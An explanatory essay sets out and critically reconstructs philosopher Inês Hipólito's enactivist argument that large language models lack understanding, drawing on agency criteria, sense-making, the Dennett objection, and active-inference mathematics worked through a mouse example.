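# Inês Hipólito on whether large language models understand

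## Who Inês Hipólito is and what she has said about language models

Inês Hipólito, a philosopher of mind and artificial intelligence (AI) at Macquarie University in Sydney, holds that the large language models (LLMs) behind chatbots such as ChatGPT do not understand the language they produce. She thinks understanding depends on an embodied agent's self-directed interaction with a world, which current LLMs lack.

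She has said little directly about that claim. She has no known book or article devoted to it, and she comes closest to stating it in a few paragraphs of a 2025 paper on agency and moral status that she wrote with two colleagues. Her other publications and interviews contain much of the philosophy behind it, but most don't mention LLMs. Any account of her position is therefore partly inference.

### Training and posts

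According to AcademicJobs, a careers site, Hipólito took her first two degrees in Portugal, then master's degrees in cognitive science (University of Lisbon, 2016) and neuroscience (King's College London, 2019), and finished a doctorate in philosophy at the University of Wollongong in Australia in 2020. Daniel Hutto, one of the two philosophers behind radical enactivism, a theory explained below, works at Wollongong. Hipólito has written with him on culture and the mind, and her later work on AI borrows from radical enactivism.

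From 2021 to 2023 she lectured at the Berlin School of Mind and Brain, part of Humboldt University, and then moved to Macquarie University, which lists her as a lecturer in the philosophy of AI. Her own website gives her title as Assistant Professor. In July 2026 the *Our people* page of Macquarie's ethics centre still listed her as a thesis supervisor, alongside Paul Formosa, the first author of the 2025 paper. She has also advised the AI company VERSES on ethics.

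Hipólito uses mathematical models of brains and behaviour in her own research. She objects to the thesis that a mind is a computer, but not to using mathematics to describe what minds do.

### The terms of the dispute

One scene can illustrate the six terms that recur in this debate. A woman comes home from a run on a hot day, fills a glass at the kitchen tap and drinks.

*Computationalism* is the view that thinking is a kind of computation. On this view, the runner's body signals that it is short of water. Her brain then encodes the signal, combines it with stored information about where the tap is, works out a plan and sends commands to her muscles. The thinking happens between the input her body supplies and the output it carries out.

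*Functionalism* is the view that a mental state is defined by what it does, whatever it is made of. For a functionalist, thirst is the state that a lack of water causes and that leads someone to drink if they believe the tap works. Anything with a state in that role is thirsty, whether it has neurons or silicon chips. Functionalism often goes together with computationalism, which is a separate view about what sort of process thinking is. In *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, Goldstein and Levinstein (2026) take a broadly functionalist approach in asking whether LLMs have the internal representations and the dispositions to act that go with beliefs and desires.

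*Enactivism* is the view that cognition is the activity of an embodied organism dealing with its environment, rather than something that happens between input and output. The runner tightens her grip as the glass gets heavier and turns off the tap as the water nears the rim, and for an enactivist this loop through eye, hand, glass and tap is itself cognition. In *Enactive Artificial Intelligence*, Hipólito, Winkle and Lie (2023) distinguish two senses in which minds are embodied. In the weak sense, the body is a tool the mind uses to gather and process information. In the strong sense, which they adopt, the body is an integral part of cognition. The difference matters for AI because an engineer who adds a camera and an arm to a conventional computer has so far achieved embodiment only in the weak sense.

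A system is *precarious* if it stops existing unless it keeps acting to maintain itself. The runner constantly loses water and would die within days if she stopped replacing it, while the glass can sit on a shelf for a century without doing anything. Birhane and McGann (2024), two other enactivists who have written about LLMs, count precariousness among the features that distinguish human language from what these models do.

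*Sense-making* follows from precariousness. It means that an organism treats things around it as good or bad for its own continued existence. Fresh water is good for the runner and seawater would harm her, and no designer had to assign those values. *Sense-Making Reconsidered*, a paper on LLMs and embodied cognition, equates the term with "the meaningful perspective of a living being". On the enactive account, bacteria that swim towards food and away from poison already have such a perspective, and they don't need to be conscious to have it.

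Hutto and Erik Myin's *radical enactivism* adds that basic cognition has no content, meaning that nothing in it can be true or false. When the runner reaches for the glass, her reach can succeed or fail, but it cannot be false. On this view, content arises only in shared social practices. If she tells her son that the tap water is safe to drink, she may be wrong, and she can make such a claim only because she grew up among people who use, question and correct sentences of that kind.

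An LLM can write that the tap water is safe to drink. To find out whether the model understands that sentence, a functionalist will look at its internal states and what they do. An enactivist will start from the fact that the model doesn't get thirsty and has no body that needs water. A radical enactivist will also ask whether the model takes part in the practices that give the sentence its meaning or only reproduces their written traces.

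### How a language model works

An LLM is a neural network, a very large set of adjustable numbers, called parameters, that turn an input into an output. Developers first train it on text from the internet, billions of words according to Communications of the ACM. The network receives a stretch of text and assigns a probability to each possible next word or word fragment, and training adjusts the parameters to make the actual continuation more probable. In a second stage, people score sample answers, and developers train another network to predict those scores. They then use the predictions to push the first network towards answers that people rate highly. Developers train many recent models further on tasks with checkable results, such as mathematics and programming.

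A model's parameters normally stay fixed while it is in use. The model takes in the user's text, produces a fragment, adds it to the text and repeats the process, so it can draw on anything earlier in the same conversation. The same loop can run an "agent", in which other software passes the model's output to tools such as a web browser and feeds the results back as more text. These details bear on Hipólito's claim because the 2025 paper says that LLMs do not learn from experience as it happens. That is true of the parameters of an ordinary deployed model, but it is harder to say whether adjustment within a conversation should also count as learning.

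### The record in order of date

The 2023 paper *Enactive Artificial Intelligence*, by Hipólito and colleagues, is about gender and robot design. Much of its evidence comes from experiments on how people see robots. In one, Swedish high school students watched a female-presenting robot answer a sexist insult, and the girls found it more credible when it replied with an argument than when it brushed the insult off or retaliated. Natural language processing, the field that includes LLMs, appears only in lists of AI technologies. Drawing on radical enactivism, Hipólito and her co-authors claim that concepts get their meaning from their use in a community's practices. They apply this claim to words such as "woman" and "nature", but not to machines that produce words. The conclusion that LLMs lack understanding would therefore be a reader's inference, though a natural one.

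Her interview on the podcast The Dissenter also dates from her Berlin years. The published description covers enactive accounts of culture and social cognition, enactive AI, and why technology is not neutral. It mentions a listener's question about AI and human cognition, but nothing about LLMs. Two other interviews are no more specific. Bonilla, the host of one, lists "Artificial Intelligence as a living system" as a topic, which seems to conflict with the view that AI lacks what living things have. But the phrase comes from the host's summary, which does not make clear whether Hipólito was describing present systems or a possible design. The RSam Podcast episode covers active inference, a mathematical theory of perception and action, and the ethics of AI.

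*The Human Roots of Artificial Intelligence* (Hipólito, 2024), the only item in this record that she wrote alone, is a commentary on *Artificial You*, a book by the philosopher Susan Schneider about AI and the future of the mind. Hipólito attacks what she calls realism about AI, the idea that AI systems exist independently of the people who make them and are morally neutral. She attributes the belief that AI is autonomous, and perhaps even intelligent, to hype, and proposes seeing AI design as a cultural practice instead. Her main worry is that designers who think of a system as an independent entity can disown responsibility for its biases. The commentary shows that she was already sceptical about machine intelligence, but it gives little support to a claim about understanding, because a system can owe its existence and values to people whether or not it can understand a sentence.

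The description of *Is anything objective?*, her conversation with Andrea Hiott on Love & Philosophy, mentions LLMs by name. The episode opens with a segment on the dangers of the computational theory of mind, another name for computationalism, and returns to the subject later. According to the description, the habit of viewing the mind as a Turing machine has shaped how people build AI and LLMs and why they see them as having "human-like consciousness and autonomy". A Turing machine is Alan Turing's abstract model of a computer, which reads and writes symbols according to fixed rules. Presumably the reasoning is that if a mind is such a machine, then a computer that converses fluently looks like a mind, or the beginnings of one. Anyone who gives up that premise loses this reason for seeing the computer as a mind.

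However, giving up the premise does not show that LLMs don't understand language, since they might understand it for some other reason. A computationalist might also hold that LLMs run the wrong computations and understand nothing. The wording is the podcast's, not Hipólito's, and it refers to consciousness and autonomy rather than understanding.

Her website also lists a special issue of the *Journal of Cultural Cognitive Science*, "Humans and Large Language Models", that she is editing with Bidisha Som and Fernando Marmolejo-Ramos. The journal has a call for papers titled "More Than Words: The Cognitive Chasm Between Humans and Large Language Models". This is probably for the same issue, since the journal and subject match, but the call does not name the editors. The phrase "cognitive chasm" fits Hipólito's other work, but even if the issue is hers, the title is weak evidence of what she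 thinks, because three editors share responsibility for the issue and the call is for other people's arguments.

Hipólito's only known direct statements about LLMs and understanding are in an April 2025 paper, *Artificial Intelligence (AI) and the Relationship between Agency, Autonomy, and Moral Patiency*. In it, Formosa, Hipólito and Montefiore (2025) mainly ask whether something could be a moral agent (able to act on moral considerations) without being a moral patient (a being to whom others owe moral duties). As part of their answer, they argue that current AI systems, including LLMs, lack even the basic agency of a bacterium. They write that systems such as ChatGPT respond mechanically to prompts, cannot learn from real-time experience and cannot get beyond their training. They call it circular reasoning to suppose that more data or computing power could produce understanding, but they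 do not explain why it is circular. They also write that an LLM may produce the words "I respect myself" but cannot develop self-respect, because it lacks the capacity to understand and value itself.

Formosa and colleagues take their denial that LLMs understand partly from the philosopher Luciano Floridi, who describes LLMs as "agency without intelligence". His phrase fits a little awkwardly with their thesis that LLMs have no genuine agency, since it grants them a form of agency. They define agency at length but never define understanding, which they mention only as something that belongs to "more advanced forms of agency". They report no tests of any model.

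The three authors leave room for future artificial systems with basic agency, and for a limited kind of moral agency, in both cases without consciousness. The claim Hipólito makes with her co-authors is therefore about current systems, and it does not commit her to the view that no machine could ever understand.

It is uncertain how much of this is Hipólito's own, because the paper does not list who wrote which parts. The section on personal autonomy builds on Formosa's earlier publications. The enactive passages on embodiment and environment are closer to Hipólito's previous work, and one cites the chapter on culture she wrote with Hutto. It is reasonable to treat those passages as her view, and safer to treat the rest as a position she shares.

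Hipólito and Podosky (2025) return to the theme of the Schneider commentary in *Beyond control*. They argue that AI seems out of control because of the social power of those who direct it, whose motives may not match the public interest, and not because it is an independent entity. They make no claim in the abstract about whether LLMs understand anything.

Most recently, Formosa, Hipólito and Montefiore (2026) published a new version of their 2025 paper as a peer-reviewed chapter, *AI and the relationship between agency, autonomy, and moral patiency*, in a Springer volume on human autonomy. In the abstract, they repeat word for word their claim that current AI systems "operate within rigid boundaries of pre-programmed objectives" and lack genuine agency.

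## The argument from agency, embodiment and shared practice

The 2025 paper bases its account of agency on the example of a bacterium. Formosa and colleagues describe a bacterium as constantly adjusting its internal processes to the conditions around it and moving towards states that help keep it alive. They count it as an agent because it pursues a goal, survival, and changes course when its surroundings change. They define basic agency as "the capacity for environmentally responsive, goal-directed action".

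To judge whether something else has this capacity, they take three criteria from *On the Morality of Artificial Agents* by Floridi and Sanders (2004). *Interactivity* means perceiving the environment and responding to it. *Autonomy* means acting without constant direction from outside. *Adaptability* means changing one's behaviour through experience. Formosa and colleagues add that an agent's goals must be its own, and they argue that LLMs fall short on every count. With one premise supplied, their case against understanding runs as follows:

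1. A basic agent responds to its environment, acts without constant outside direction and changes its behaviour through experience, in pursuit of goals of its own.
2. Designers specify an LLM's goals in advance. The model reacts to prompts and does not learn from experience as it happens.
3. So an LLM is not a basic agent.
4. Nothing can understand language unless it is at least a basic agent.
5. So an LLM does not understand language.

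The paper contains the first three steps. The fourth is missing, and the authors assert the fifth without deriving it.

Formosa and colleagues argue that developers choose what training rewards, so any purpose a user sees in the model's answers comes from the developers. They compare this to a robot's gesture, which an onlooker may take for an intentional act although a designer put it there. They also cite John Searle's Chinese Room, a thought experiment in which a man who knows no Chinese answers questions in Chinese by following a rulebook. Searle devised it to show that following rules for symbols is not enough for understanding, but Formosa and colleagues use it to illustrate an illusion of agency.

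The claim about learning is harder to reconcile with the example of the bacterium. A swimming *E. coli* compares the sugar around it with the sugar it met a few seconds earlier, and tends to keep going if the level is rising. This very short memory gives the cell no new goals. If it is enough for adaptability, an LLM that meets an invented word early in a conversation and uses it correctly later seems to adapt as well. The authors could insist on lasting change, but a single bacterium probably wouldn't meet that requirement. They also grant later that AI systems can produce sentences that "respond dynamically to human input".

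They call scaling, which means training with more data and computing power, circular without explaining why. They may mean that people who expect scaling to produce understanding cite better answers as evidence, which assumes that good answers constitute understanding or are a reliable sign of it. Sceptics dispute exactly that assumption. The charge is fair against someone who offers only test scores, but not against a functionalist who has separate reasons for thinking that the right capacities amount to understanding. A functionalist can also make the same charge against anyone who defines understanding as something only embodied agents have, since that definition rules out LLMs whatever they do.

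### Where understanding comes in

The authors mention only three times that LLMs lack understanding: when they cite Floridi, when they dismiss scaling, and in their example about self-respect, where they refer to self-understanding. Everywhere else they conclude that LLMs lack agency or autonomy.

In their remark about scaling, they call understanding "inherent to more advanced forms of agency", which implies that every advanced agent understands. This doesn't imply premise 4, the converse claim that only agents understand, because a trait inherent to one group can also occur in others. Warm blood, for example, is inherent to being a mammal, but birds have it too.

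Floridi (2023), in *AI as Agency Without Intelligence*, argues that LLMs understand nothing because they work on the formal structure of texts and not on their meaning. But he calls them a new form of agency, because they can "learn" and improve their behaviour without being intelligent. His denial that they understand is therefore not based on a lack of agency, so Formosa and colleagues cannot use it to support premise 4 either.

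The enactivist idea of sense-making offers a better argument. Gonçalves (2025), in *Enactivism and the cognitivist triad*, points out that a chemist could describe every reaction between sucrose and a bacterium without using the word "food", because sucrose is food only to an organism that must feed to maintain itself. An LLM doesn't have to maintain itself, so on this account the words it handles have meaning only for its users. Adding sensors and motors would not change that. *Interoceptive machine framework* (2026), a proposal for AI systems that regulate an internal state as a body does, treats the claim that sensing and moving are not enough for intrinsic meaning as central to enactivism.

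Hipólito appears to accept something close to this. *Measuring the Machine* (2026), which is about evaluating generative AI, summarises a framework for minimal sentience that she proposed with co-authors. The framework has three conditions: active self-maintenance, historical adaptability and autonomous agency. According to the summary, these conditions separate intelligent pattern recognition from genuine participation in meaning-making. This is the closest her work comes to premise 4. However, the framework is about sentience, roughly the capacity to feel, and the 2025 paper distinguishes consciousness from basic agency.

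Even if sense-making is necessary for understanding, it isn't sufficient. Sugar is good for a bacterium, but no bacterium understands the sentence "There is sugar in the tea." Understanding language must require something besides having needs, and Hipólito's earlier writings suggest that it is membership of a community.

### Meaning in shared practice

Hipólito and colleagues build on the claim that concepts get their meaning from use. They add that enculturation, the process of growing into a community's practices, shapes everything from bodily experience to abstract reasoning.

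Radical enactivists have an argument for looking to practices here rather than to states inside the head. Gonçalves presents it under Hutto and Myin's name for it, the hard problem of content. Many theories try to explain how a brain state represents something in the world by starting from the fact that the two reliably vary together. But the number of rings in a tree also varies with the tree's age, and the rings cannot be true or false. Hutto and Myin conclude that covariation does not amount to content. By the same reasoning, if a pattern of activity in an LLM appeared whenever a text mentioned sour milk, that alone would not make the pattern a thought about sour milk.

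The same reasoning limits what Hipólito can say about bacteria. Gonçalves notes that, for radical enactivists, anyone who speaks of sense-making may already be conceding something to the theory of mental representation. Hipólito can avoid this problem by saying only that some things are good or bad for a bacterium, not that the bacterium represents them as such.

In her commentary on Schneider, Hipólito rejects a form of realism about AI, which she illustrates by imagining that people discover a system that had always existed in an abstract domain independent of human thought. She does defend realism about self-determining agents, drawing on Simone de Beauvoir's *The Ethics of Ambiguity*.

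A reader could infer from the 2023 paper and the commentary that an LLM's sentences mean something to the community that uses the language but not to the model, because meaning lies in a community's use of words and an LLM is a product of that community rather than a member of it. The doubtful step in this argument is the claim that an LLM is not a member.

If meaning is use, the way LLMs use words is some evidence that they understand them. They put words where competent speakers would, and people correct them during training. Hipólito would have to reply that using a word also involves acting on what other people say and answering for what one says oneself.

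### The cook and the chatbot

Suppose a man asks his neighbour, a cook, whether milk he opened five days ago is still safe to drink, and types the same question into a chatbot. Both reply that it is probably fine if it has stayed in the fridge, but that he should throw it out if it smells sour.

A computationalist would need to know how the cook and the chatbot arrived at the answer before crediting either with understanding. The cook presumably combined what she knows about milk, temperature and time. On this view, the chatbot also understood the question if its network carried out the right kind of computation over similar information, but not if it only retrieved a sentence that fitted the wording.

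A functionalist would need to know what else the states behind the chatbot's answer do. Would the chatbot change its advice on hearing that the carton had spent a night on the counter, reason the same way about cream, and order more milk if it also managed the man's shopping? If the answers to these questions were good enough, a functionalist could credit the chatbot with understanding even if its internal workings were quite unlike the cook's.

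Judging from her published views, Hipólito would need to know about the life of whoever is answering. The cook eats, and bad food can make her ill. She learned to call food "safe" in kitchens where people tasted things, warned one another and took the blame when a guest fell sick. If her neighbour is ill tomorrow, she will have to face him. Nothing comparable happens to the chatbot. A chemical sensor in the fridge might matter to a functionalist, but it would give the chatbot a body only in the weak sense of a source of information.

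A cook with a lifelong milk allergy and no sense of smell can understand a question about sour milk perfectly well, so Hipólito can't require that the cook has drunk milk. She must require something more general, namely a life in which some things matter and practices that connect words to that life. That is more plausible, but it makes the link between having a stake in something and understanding a particular sentence much looser. The allergic cook knows about sour milk from what other people have told her. A functionalist will ask why an LLM, which has taken in far more of what people have said about milk, can't understand it in the same way. Hipólito's best reply is that the cook fits the testimony into a life that already contains food and illness, while the LLM has only the testimony. The two sides disagree mainly about whether that difference matters for understanding itself or only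 for how people acquire it.

### Who gave the bacterium its goal?

Premise 2 treats the fact that designers specified LLMs' goals as a reason against calling LLMs agents. But the bacterium did not choose its goal either. Natural selection favoured cells that moved towards food, and bacteria alive today inherited that tendency. If goals that come from outside don't count towards agency, the bacterium is not an agent.

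The classic source for this objection is Daniel Dennett's *Evolution, Error and Intentionality* (1988). Dennett thought that human purposes derive from natural selection much as a robot's derive from its engineers, and that a shopping list in the head has no more meaning of its own than one on paper. In *Postscript, 1994* (1994), he recalls that philosophers dismissed the suggestion that people are survival machines for their genes as too radical, which dumbfounded him because the biology behind it was uncontroversial.

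Formosa and colleagues come close to the difficulty when they discuss full autonomy. They compare current AI systems to people formed by strongly oppressive socialisation, whose values others have imposed on them. But these people understand their language as well as anyone, so imposed values may make them less autonomous without impairing their understanding of language.

The best enactivist answer rests on who stands to lose, rather than on where a need came from. A bacterium that finds no food falls apart, whereas a chess program is unchanged by losing a game, and the loss matters only to people who care about chess. Evolution explains how the bacterium came to need food, but the need is still the bacterium's. An LLM has no such need. It also doesn't produce or sustain itself, and *Transforming Agency. On the mode of existence of Large Language Models* (Barandiaran and Almendros, 2024)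 lists this among the conditions for autonomous agency that LLMs fail to meet.

Dennett's supporters can point to organisms that act against their own survival. A worker honeybee usually dies after stinging a mammal, but the sting benefits a colony that shares its genes. This shows that organisms have goals besides self-maintenance, though not that the bee had nothing to lose.

A more serious problem is that engineers might be able to build something with a stake of its own, such as a robot that wears out for good unless it keeps finding materials and rebuilding its parts. If such a robot has something to lose, then having a stake depends on how a system is organised, and a functionalist can add that organisation to the list of capacities that matter. Gonçalves accepts this result, and argues in the dissertation that autopoietic enactivism, the version that explains cognition through the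 way living things produce themselves, is itself a biologically grounded form of functionalism. On this view, anything with the right self-producing organisation would be alive and cognitive, whether it was made of carbon or silicon.

If Gonçalves is right, the stake argument is a proposal about which functions matter and doesn't refute functionalism. Many functionalists look at the roles of particular states, such as the belief that the milk is sour, while the enactivist looks at whether the whole system keeps itself in existence. An LLM could have states that play the right roles and still fail the enactivist's test, but it would fail because it lacks a function, not because engineers made it.

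### Functional criteria and goals of one's own

The sources that Formosa and colleagues rely on for their account of agency are largely functional too. Their definitions are more demanding than the originals:

| Criterion | 2004 definition | 2025 definition |
|---|---|---|
| Interactivity | A stimulus changes the system's state | The system directly perceives its environment and responds, with sensing and movement working together |
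| Autonomy | The system can change its state without a stimulus | The system acts without constant outside direction and shows some self-determination |
| Adaptability | The system can change the rules by which its state changes | The system learns from experience and extends its abilities |

An LLM comes closer to meeting the 2004 definitions. A prompt changes its state, and in an agent loop it can keep working without further instructions from the user. Whether it can change its own rules depends on what Floridi and Sanders call the level of abstraction, the set of features an observer chooses to look at. At the level of the conversation, a model that answers differently after a correction has changed its rules, but an engineer who inspects its parameters will find them unchanged.

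*Ethics of Designing Artificial Agents* (2008), a reply to Floridi and Sanders, separates the user's level from the designer's to highlight differences between people and computers. This separation helps to decide who is responsible for a program, but not to identify intrinsic goals, because a biochemist can also describe a bacterium at a level where fixed chemical rules account for everything it does. Floridi and Sanders chose their definitions so that artificial systems without mental states could count as agents, and those definitions don't distinguish a system's own goals from goals that someone gave it.

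Dennett's view is difficult to use in support of this argument for the same reason. Formosa and colleagues cite him for the idea that agents pursue self-defined objectives, and they write that AI's goal-directedness, seen through his "intentional stance" (explaining a thing's behaviour by attributing beliefs and goals to it), is "more apparent than real". The philosopher Leonard Dung, in *Understanding Artificial Agency*, adopts Dennett's test, by which a system has a goal if attributing the goal helps to predict, understand or control what it does. Bacteria pass this test, as do chess programs and large language models, to which Dung attributes the goal of predicting text accurately. A pocket calculator fails because it has no state that it keeps seeking. The test identifies patterns in behaviour, which are as real in a chess program as in a bacterium.

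Functional criteria can still capture part of what Formosa and colleagues want. Dung treats goal-directedness as one of five dimensions of agency, along with autonomy, efficacy, planning and acting for reasons. ChatGPT does badly on autonomy because it acts only when someone prompts it, and an LLM without added tools does badly on efficacy because it can only output text. High autonomy, in Dung's account, requires a system to learn enough to develop goals that its designer did not intentionally give it. Cats meet that standard. Researchers could apply this test for having goals of one's own to a machine. But meeting the standard is a matter of degree, and a system could meet it even if nothing were at stake for that system.

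Premise 1 therefore combines two ideas with different support. The work of Floridi, Sanders and Dennett can support the parts about responding, adapting and pursuing goals. The requirement that the goals be intrinsic comes from enactivism, and it is only as strong as the argument about having something to lose.

### Machines that might qualify

Formosa and colleagues use four levels from the philosopher James Moor to explain what kind of future machine might count as a moral agent, and they illustrate the levels with toasters. A toaster that burns someone's hand merely has ethically relevant effects. One with a warning light has a designer's concern for safety built into it. An "explicit ethical agent" would turn on its light because it had deliberated and concluded that it ought to warn people. A "full ethical agent" would also have consciousness, intentionality and free will.

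Formosa and colleagues suggest that an unconscious explicit ethical agent might be a moral agent in a limited sense, provided it could weigh competing principles across a wide range of new situations. They add that it might need a body, or at least the ability to sense and respond to its environment. They repeat in the abstract of their 2026 chapter that they do not rule out such a system.

This is hard to reconcile with premise 4 if that premise depends on having something at stake. A machine that could pick out what matters morally in an unfamiliar situation would seem to understand something about that situation, yet the authors do not require it to be alive or to have anything to lose. They could reply that the machine would only appear to deliberate, a possibility they raise, or they could add self-maintenance to the requirements, which would make their account of moral agency consistent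 with the bacterium example. Otherwise, their example suggests that a machine could understand without having anything at stake.

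## What active inference adds to the argument

Hipólito's work in cognitive science suggests a more exact way to describe what LLMs might lack. She uses active inference, a mathematical framework in which an agent perceives and acts to minimise a quantity called free energy. The framework's equations give the agent a reason to look for information it doesn't have. The objective for the first stage of LLM training contains no such reason. Other active inference researchers have made this comparison, but Hipólito is not known to have done so.

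### Perceiving and choosing where to look

A mouse is at a fork in a tunnel. Food is equally likely to be on the left or the right, and a mark on the wall points to the correct side. The mouse can't see the food, so the food's location is a hidden state, *s*. Anything the mouse does see is an observation, *o*. To model the mouse, a researcher writes down a *generative model*, which specifies how probable each location is and how probable each observation is given each location.

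*Variational free energy* measures how badly the mouse's current beliefs fit what it has just seen:

F = KL[q(s) || p(s|o)] − ln p(o)

Here q(s) is the probability the mouse currently gives to each location, and p(s|o) is the probability it should give to each after the observation, according to the generative model. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the first set of probabilities is from the second, and it is zero when they match. The last term, −ln p(o), is the *surprise*, the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave the observation beforehand, so improbable observations have high surprise.

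Suppose the mark is correct nine times out of ten, and the mouse sees it pointing left. The model gave that observation a probability of one half, so the surprise is about 0.69 nats (the unit for natural logarithms). If the mouse still considers both sides equally likely, when it should be 90% confident in the left, the KL term adds 0.51 and the free energy is 1.20. When the mouse updates its beliefs, which is what active inference takes perception to be, the free energy falls to 0.69.

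To choose an action, the mouse has to evaluate observations it hasn't made yet. *Expected free energy* gives each possible course of action, π, a score:

G(π) = −E[KL[q(s|o,π) || q(s|π)]] − E[ln p(o|C)]

E stands for the average over the observations the mouse expects if it follows π. The first average is the expected information gain, or how far the mouse expects an observation to move its beliefs from q(s|π) to q(s|o,π). The second is the expected log preference, where C stands for the mouse's preferences and p(o|C) is high for observations it prefers. *Inferential planning in the frontal cortex* calls these epistemic value and pragmatic value. Both enter G with a minus sign, so the mouse chooses the action with the lowest G.

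Now suppose the mark is always right, and the mouse can either look at it or not, with no preference for either in itself. The two possible food locations are equally likely, so looking would make the mouse certain and gain it ln 2, or about 0.69 nats, of information. Not looking gains nothing, so the mouse looks. If the mark points left, the mouse has nothing more to learn about the food's location, and its preferences decide which way it goes. If the researcher has set p(o|C) at 0.9 for finding food and 0.1 for finding an empty tunnel, G is 0.11 for going left and 2.30 for going right, so the mouse goes left.

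Active inference expresses a preference as a probability. *Active Inference and Human–Computer Interaction* (2024) cites a helpful explanation of this, in which the agent assumes that it has achieved its goals and infers which actions would most probably have led to them.

### What pretraining rewards

In pretraining, the first stage of an LLM's training, developers adjust the network to reduce this loss:

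L = −Σ ln p(next token | earlier tokens)

A token is a word or word fragment, p is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next, and Σ adds up the results over the whole text. Each term is a surprise, the same −ln p(o) as in the formula for F, with a token as the observation. Both frameworks therefore reward prediction. They also share a good deal of mathematics. *An Investigation of the Free Energy Principle for Emotion Recognition* notes that minimising free energy is equivalent to maximising the "evidence lower bound", a standard objective in machine learning. But nothing in the LLM's loss corresponds to G, because the loss scores predictions about text developers have supplied and doesn't score actions that would change what the model reads next.

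Suppose the training texts include many stories about the mouse that leave out the mark. "The mouse found its food on the" is followed by "left" in half of them and "right" in the other half. The best a model can do on a new story is to give each word a probability of one half, for an average loss of 0.69 nats on that word. If it gives "left" a probability of 90%, its average loss rises to 1.20. If the stories do mention the mark, the model can use that cue, and the loss can fall almost to zero. But when the text leaves out the cue, a model in pretraining can't go and find it, whereas the mouse can remove its 0.69 nats of uncertainty by looking.

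### Learning by acting

In *Generating meaning* (2024), Giovanni Pezzulo and colleagues turn this difference into an argument about meaning. Kulveit, von Stengel and Leventov (2023) summarise and dispute the argument in *Predictive Minds*. According to them, Pezzulo and colleagues accept that organisms and generative AI both rely on generative models, but argue that the two acquire these models in fundamentally different ways. An organism learns by acting and predicting what will follow. This gives it a core understanding and a sense that things matter, and its later knowledge builds on both. *Shared worlds, shared minds* (2025) restates the contrast and adds that an action such as an eye movement precedes almost every sensation, and that organisms have to survive while they learn.

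Kulveit and colleagues think the difference is mostly one of degree. An LLM's output already affects the world when users carry out its plans, when other software acts on it, and when it ends up on web pages that developers use to train later models. They argue that LLMs in 2023 lacked a fast way to perceive those effects. They compare pretraining to overhearing human conversations that switch at random, every few minutes, between different years, contexts and speakers. They expected developers to close the gap for commercial reasons, for example by training models on their conversations with users or by updating them continuously. They saw web search as a minimal step towards this.

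This is a good reply to the claim that LLMs can't act, but a weaker reply to the claim that nothing matters to them. A model that perceived the effects of its own outputs might predict those effects better and still have nothing at stake.

*Active inference goes to school*, a 2024 paper on education, is more cautious than Hipólito. It agrees that current LLMs don't learn actively, and says that any understanding an LLM had would be based on the embodied human experience behind its training text. But it also says it is impossible to rule out disembodied systems achieving understanding "in some sense".

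### Hipólito's papers on the framework

Hipólito's own papers on active inference are mostly about an earlier question, whether an organism contains anything like the beliefs and models in the equations.

In *Is the free-energy principle a formal theory of semantics?*, Ramstead, Friston and Hipólito (2020) argue that it is, in a thin sense. They separate an organism from its surroundings by a *Markov blanket*, a statistical boundary made up of the states through which inside and outside affect each other. Given such a boundary, they argue, each average internal state corresponds to a set of probabilities about what lies outside. Radical enactivists object that covariation alone isn't content. They reply that free energy measures how well sensory data fit a hypothesis about their cause, which they think gives the internal states a kind of content. They prefer to call these states "phenotypic"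 rather than neural representations because the whole body's internal states carry the content, not just the brain's. They leave open how such a state could misrepresent something.

Two of the paper's conclusions bear on LLMs, though it isn't about them. The authors describe their view as closest to functionalism, because different physical states could realise the same belief. They also distinguish this basic content from the content of sentences. Probabilities of this kind aren't true or false, and agents need practices such as truth-telling and story-telling, which build on the basic capacity, to get from them to statements. One could infer that an LLM has learned from the products of those practices without having the basic capacity. That would fit Hipólito's later views well, though she has not made this argument.

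In the preprint *Free-Energy Principle, Computationalism and Realism*, van Es and Hipólito (2020) reject the idea that organisms literally implement and use these statistical models. They call this realist view "unwarranted and conceptually incoherent" and defend instrumentalism, the view that the models are tools scientists use to describe organisms. A falling stone doesn't represent the law by which it falls, and they think brain imaging alone can't show that a brain represents anything. Hipólito and van Es (2022) defend instrumentalism again in *Free-energy pragmatics*.

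Kirchhoff, Kiverstein and Robertson disagree. In *The Literalist Fallacy & the Free Energy Principle*, they call the instrumentalist position misguided and accuse its defenders of a fallacy. Karl Friston, who originated the free-energy principle, seems closer to Hipólito. In *The Physics of 'As If'*, he remarks that the founding literature is full of phrases like "as if" and "appears to".

Hipólito also co-wrote *Designing explainable artificial intelligence with active inference* (Albarracin, Hipólito and colleagues, 2023), which proposes an AI system with an explicit generative model. Each factor in the model has a label, so an auditor could see what contributed to a decision. Higher levels of the model would treat the conclusions of lower levels as data, which would let the system draw inferences about its own state. An LLM could then put the results into ordinary language. The paper puts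 "understanding" in quotation marks when describing what the LLM would help such a system to express. It reports no tests of the design.

This proposal fits easily with instrumentalism, since engineers can put a statistical model into a machine whether or not brains contain one. The two papers from 2020 are harder to reconcile. Ramstead and colleagues conclude that structures inside an organism bear content, while van Es and Hipólito treat the model as belonging to the scientist. Ramstead and colleagues soften their conclusion by saying that an organism behaves as if it had beliefs about its surroundings. But if bearing content requires no more than that, an LLM may qualify too, because an observer can describe its behaviour in the same way.

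If Hipólito's instrumentalism is right, the machine that Albarracin and colleagues propose would literally use a generative model and a mouse would not. She presumably doesn't think the machine would therefore understand more than the mouse. So she can't hold that understanding is a matter of running the equations of active inference, and an LLM's failure to run them can't show that it doesn't understand.

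Hipólito also has a professional connection to this technology. Albarracin and colleagues list her at the research lab of VERSES, a company that develops AI based on active inference and helped pay for the paper's open-access publication. VERSES (2023) announced in August of that year that she was joining as its AI ethicist, and the Royal College of Psychiatrists' profile *Dr Inês Hipólito* also calls her a senior research engineer there. On its page *Active Inference Research*, the company presents a game-playing system, AXIOM, that beat Google DeepMind's Dreamer V3, and a robotics system that works without pretraining. VERSES stands to gain if people come to believe that LLMs lack something active inference can provide, although this doesn't make her arguments any weaker.

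### From the mathematics to a verdict on LLMs

The formalism's breadth is one obstacle to using it against LLMs. In their appendix, Ramstead and colleagues apply the basic equations to any randomly fluctuating system that keeps returning to a characteristic set of states, and they say that anything with a Markov blanket will look as if it is minimising surprise. Two pendulum clocks on the same beam tend to fall into step, and a physicist could describe each as inferring the state of the other, though nobody thinks the clocks understand anything. Wiese (2022), in *Does the metaphysical dog wag its formal tail?*, discusses a related complaint by Bruineberg and colleagues that philosophers tend to draw strong metaphysical claims from this formalism.

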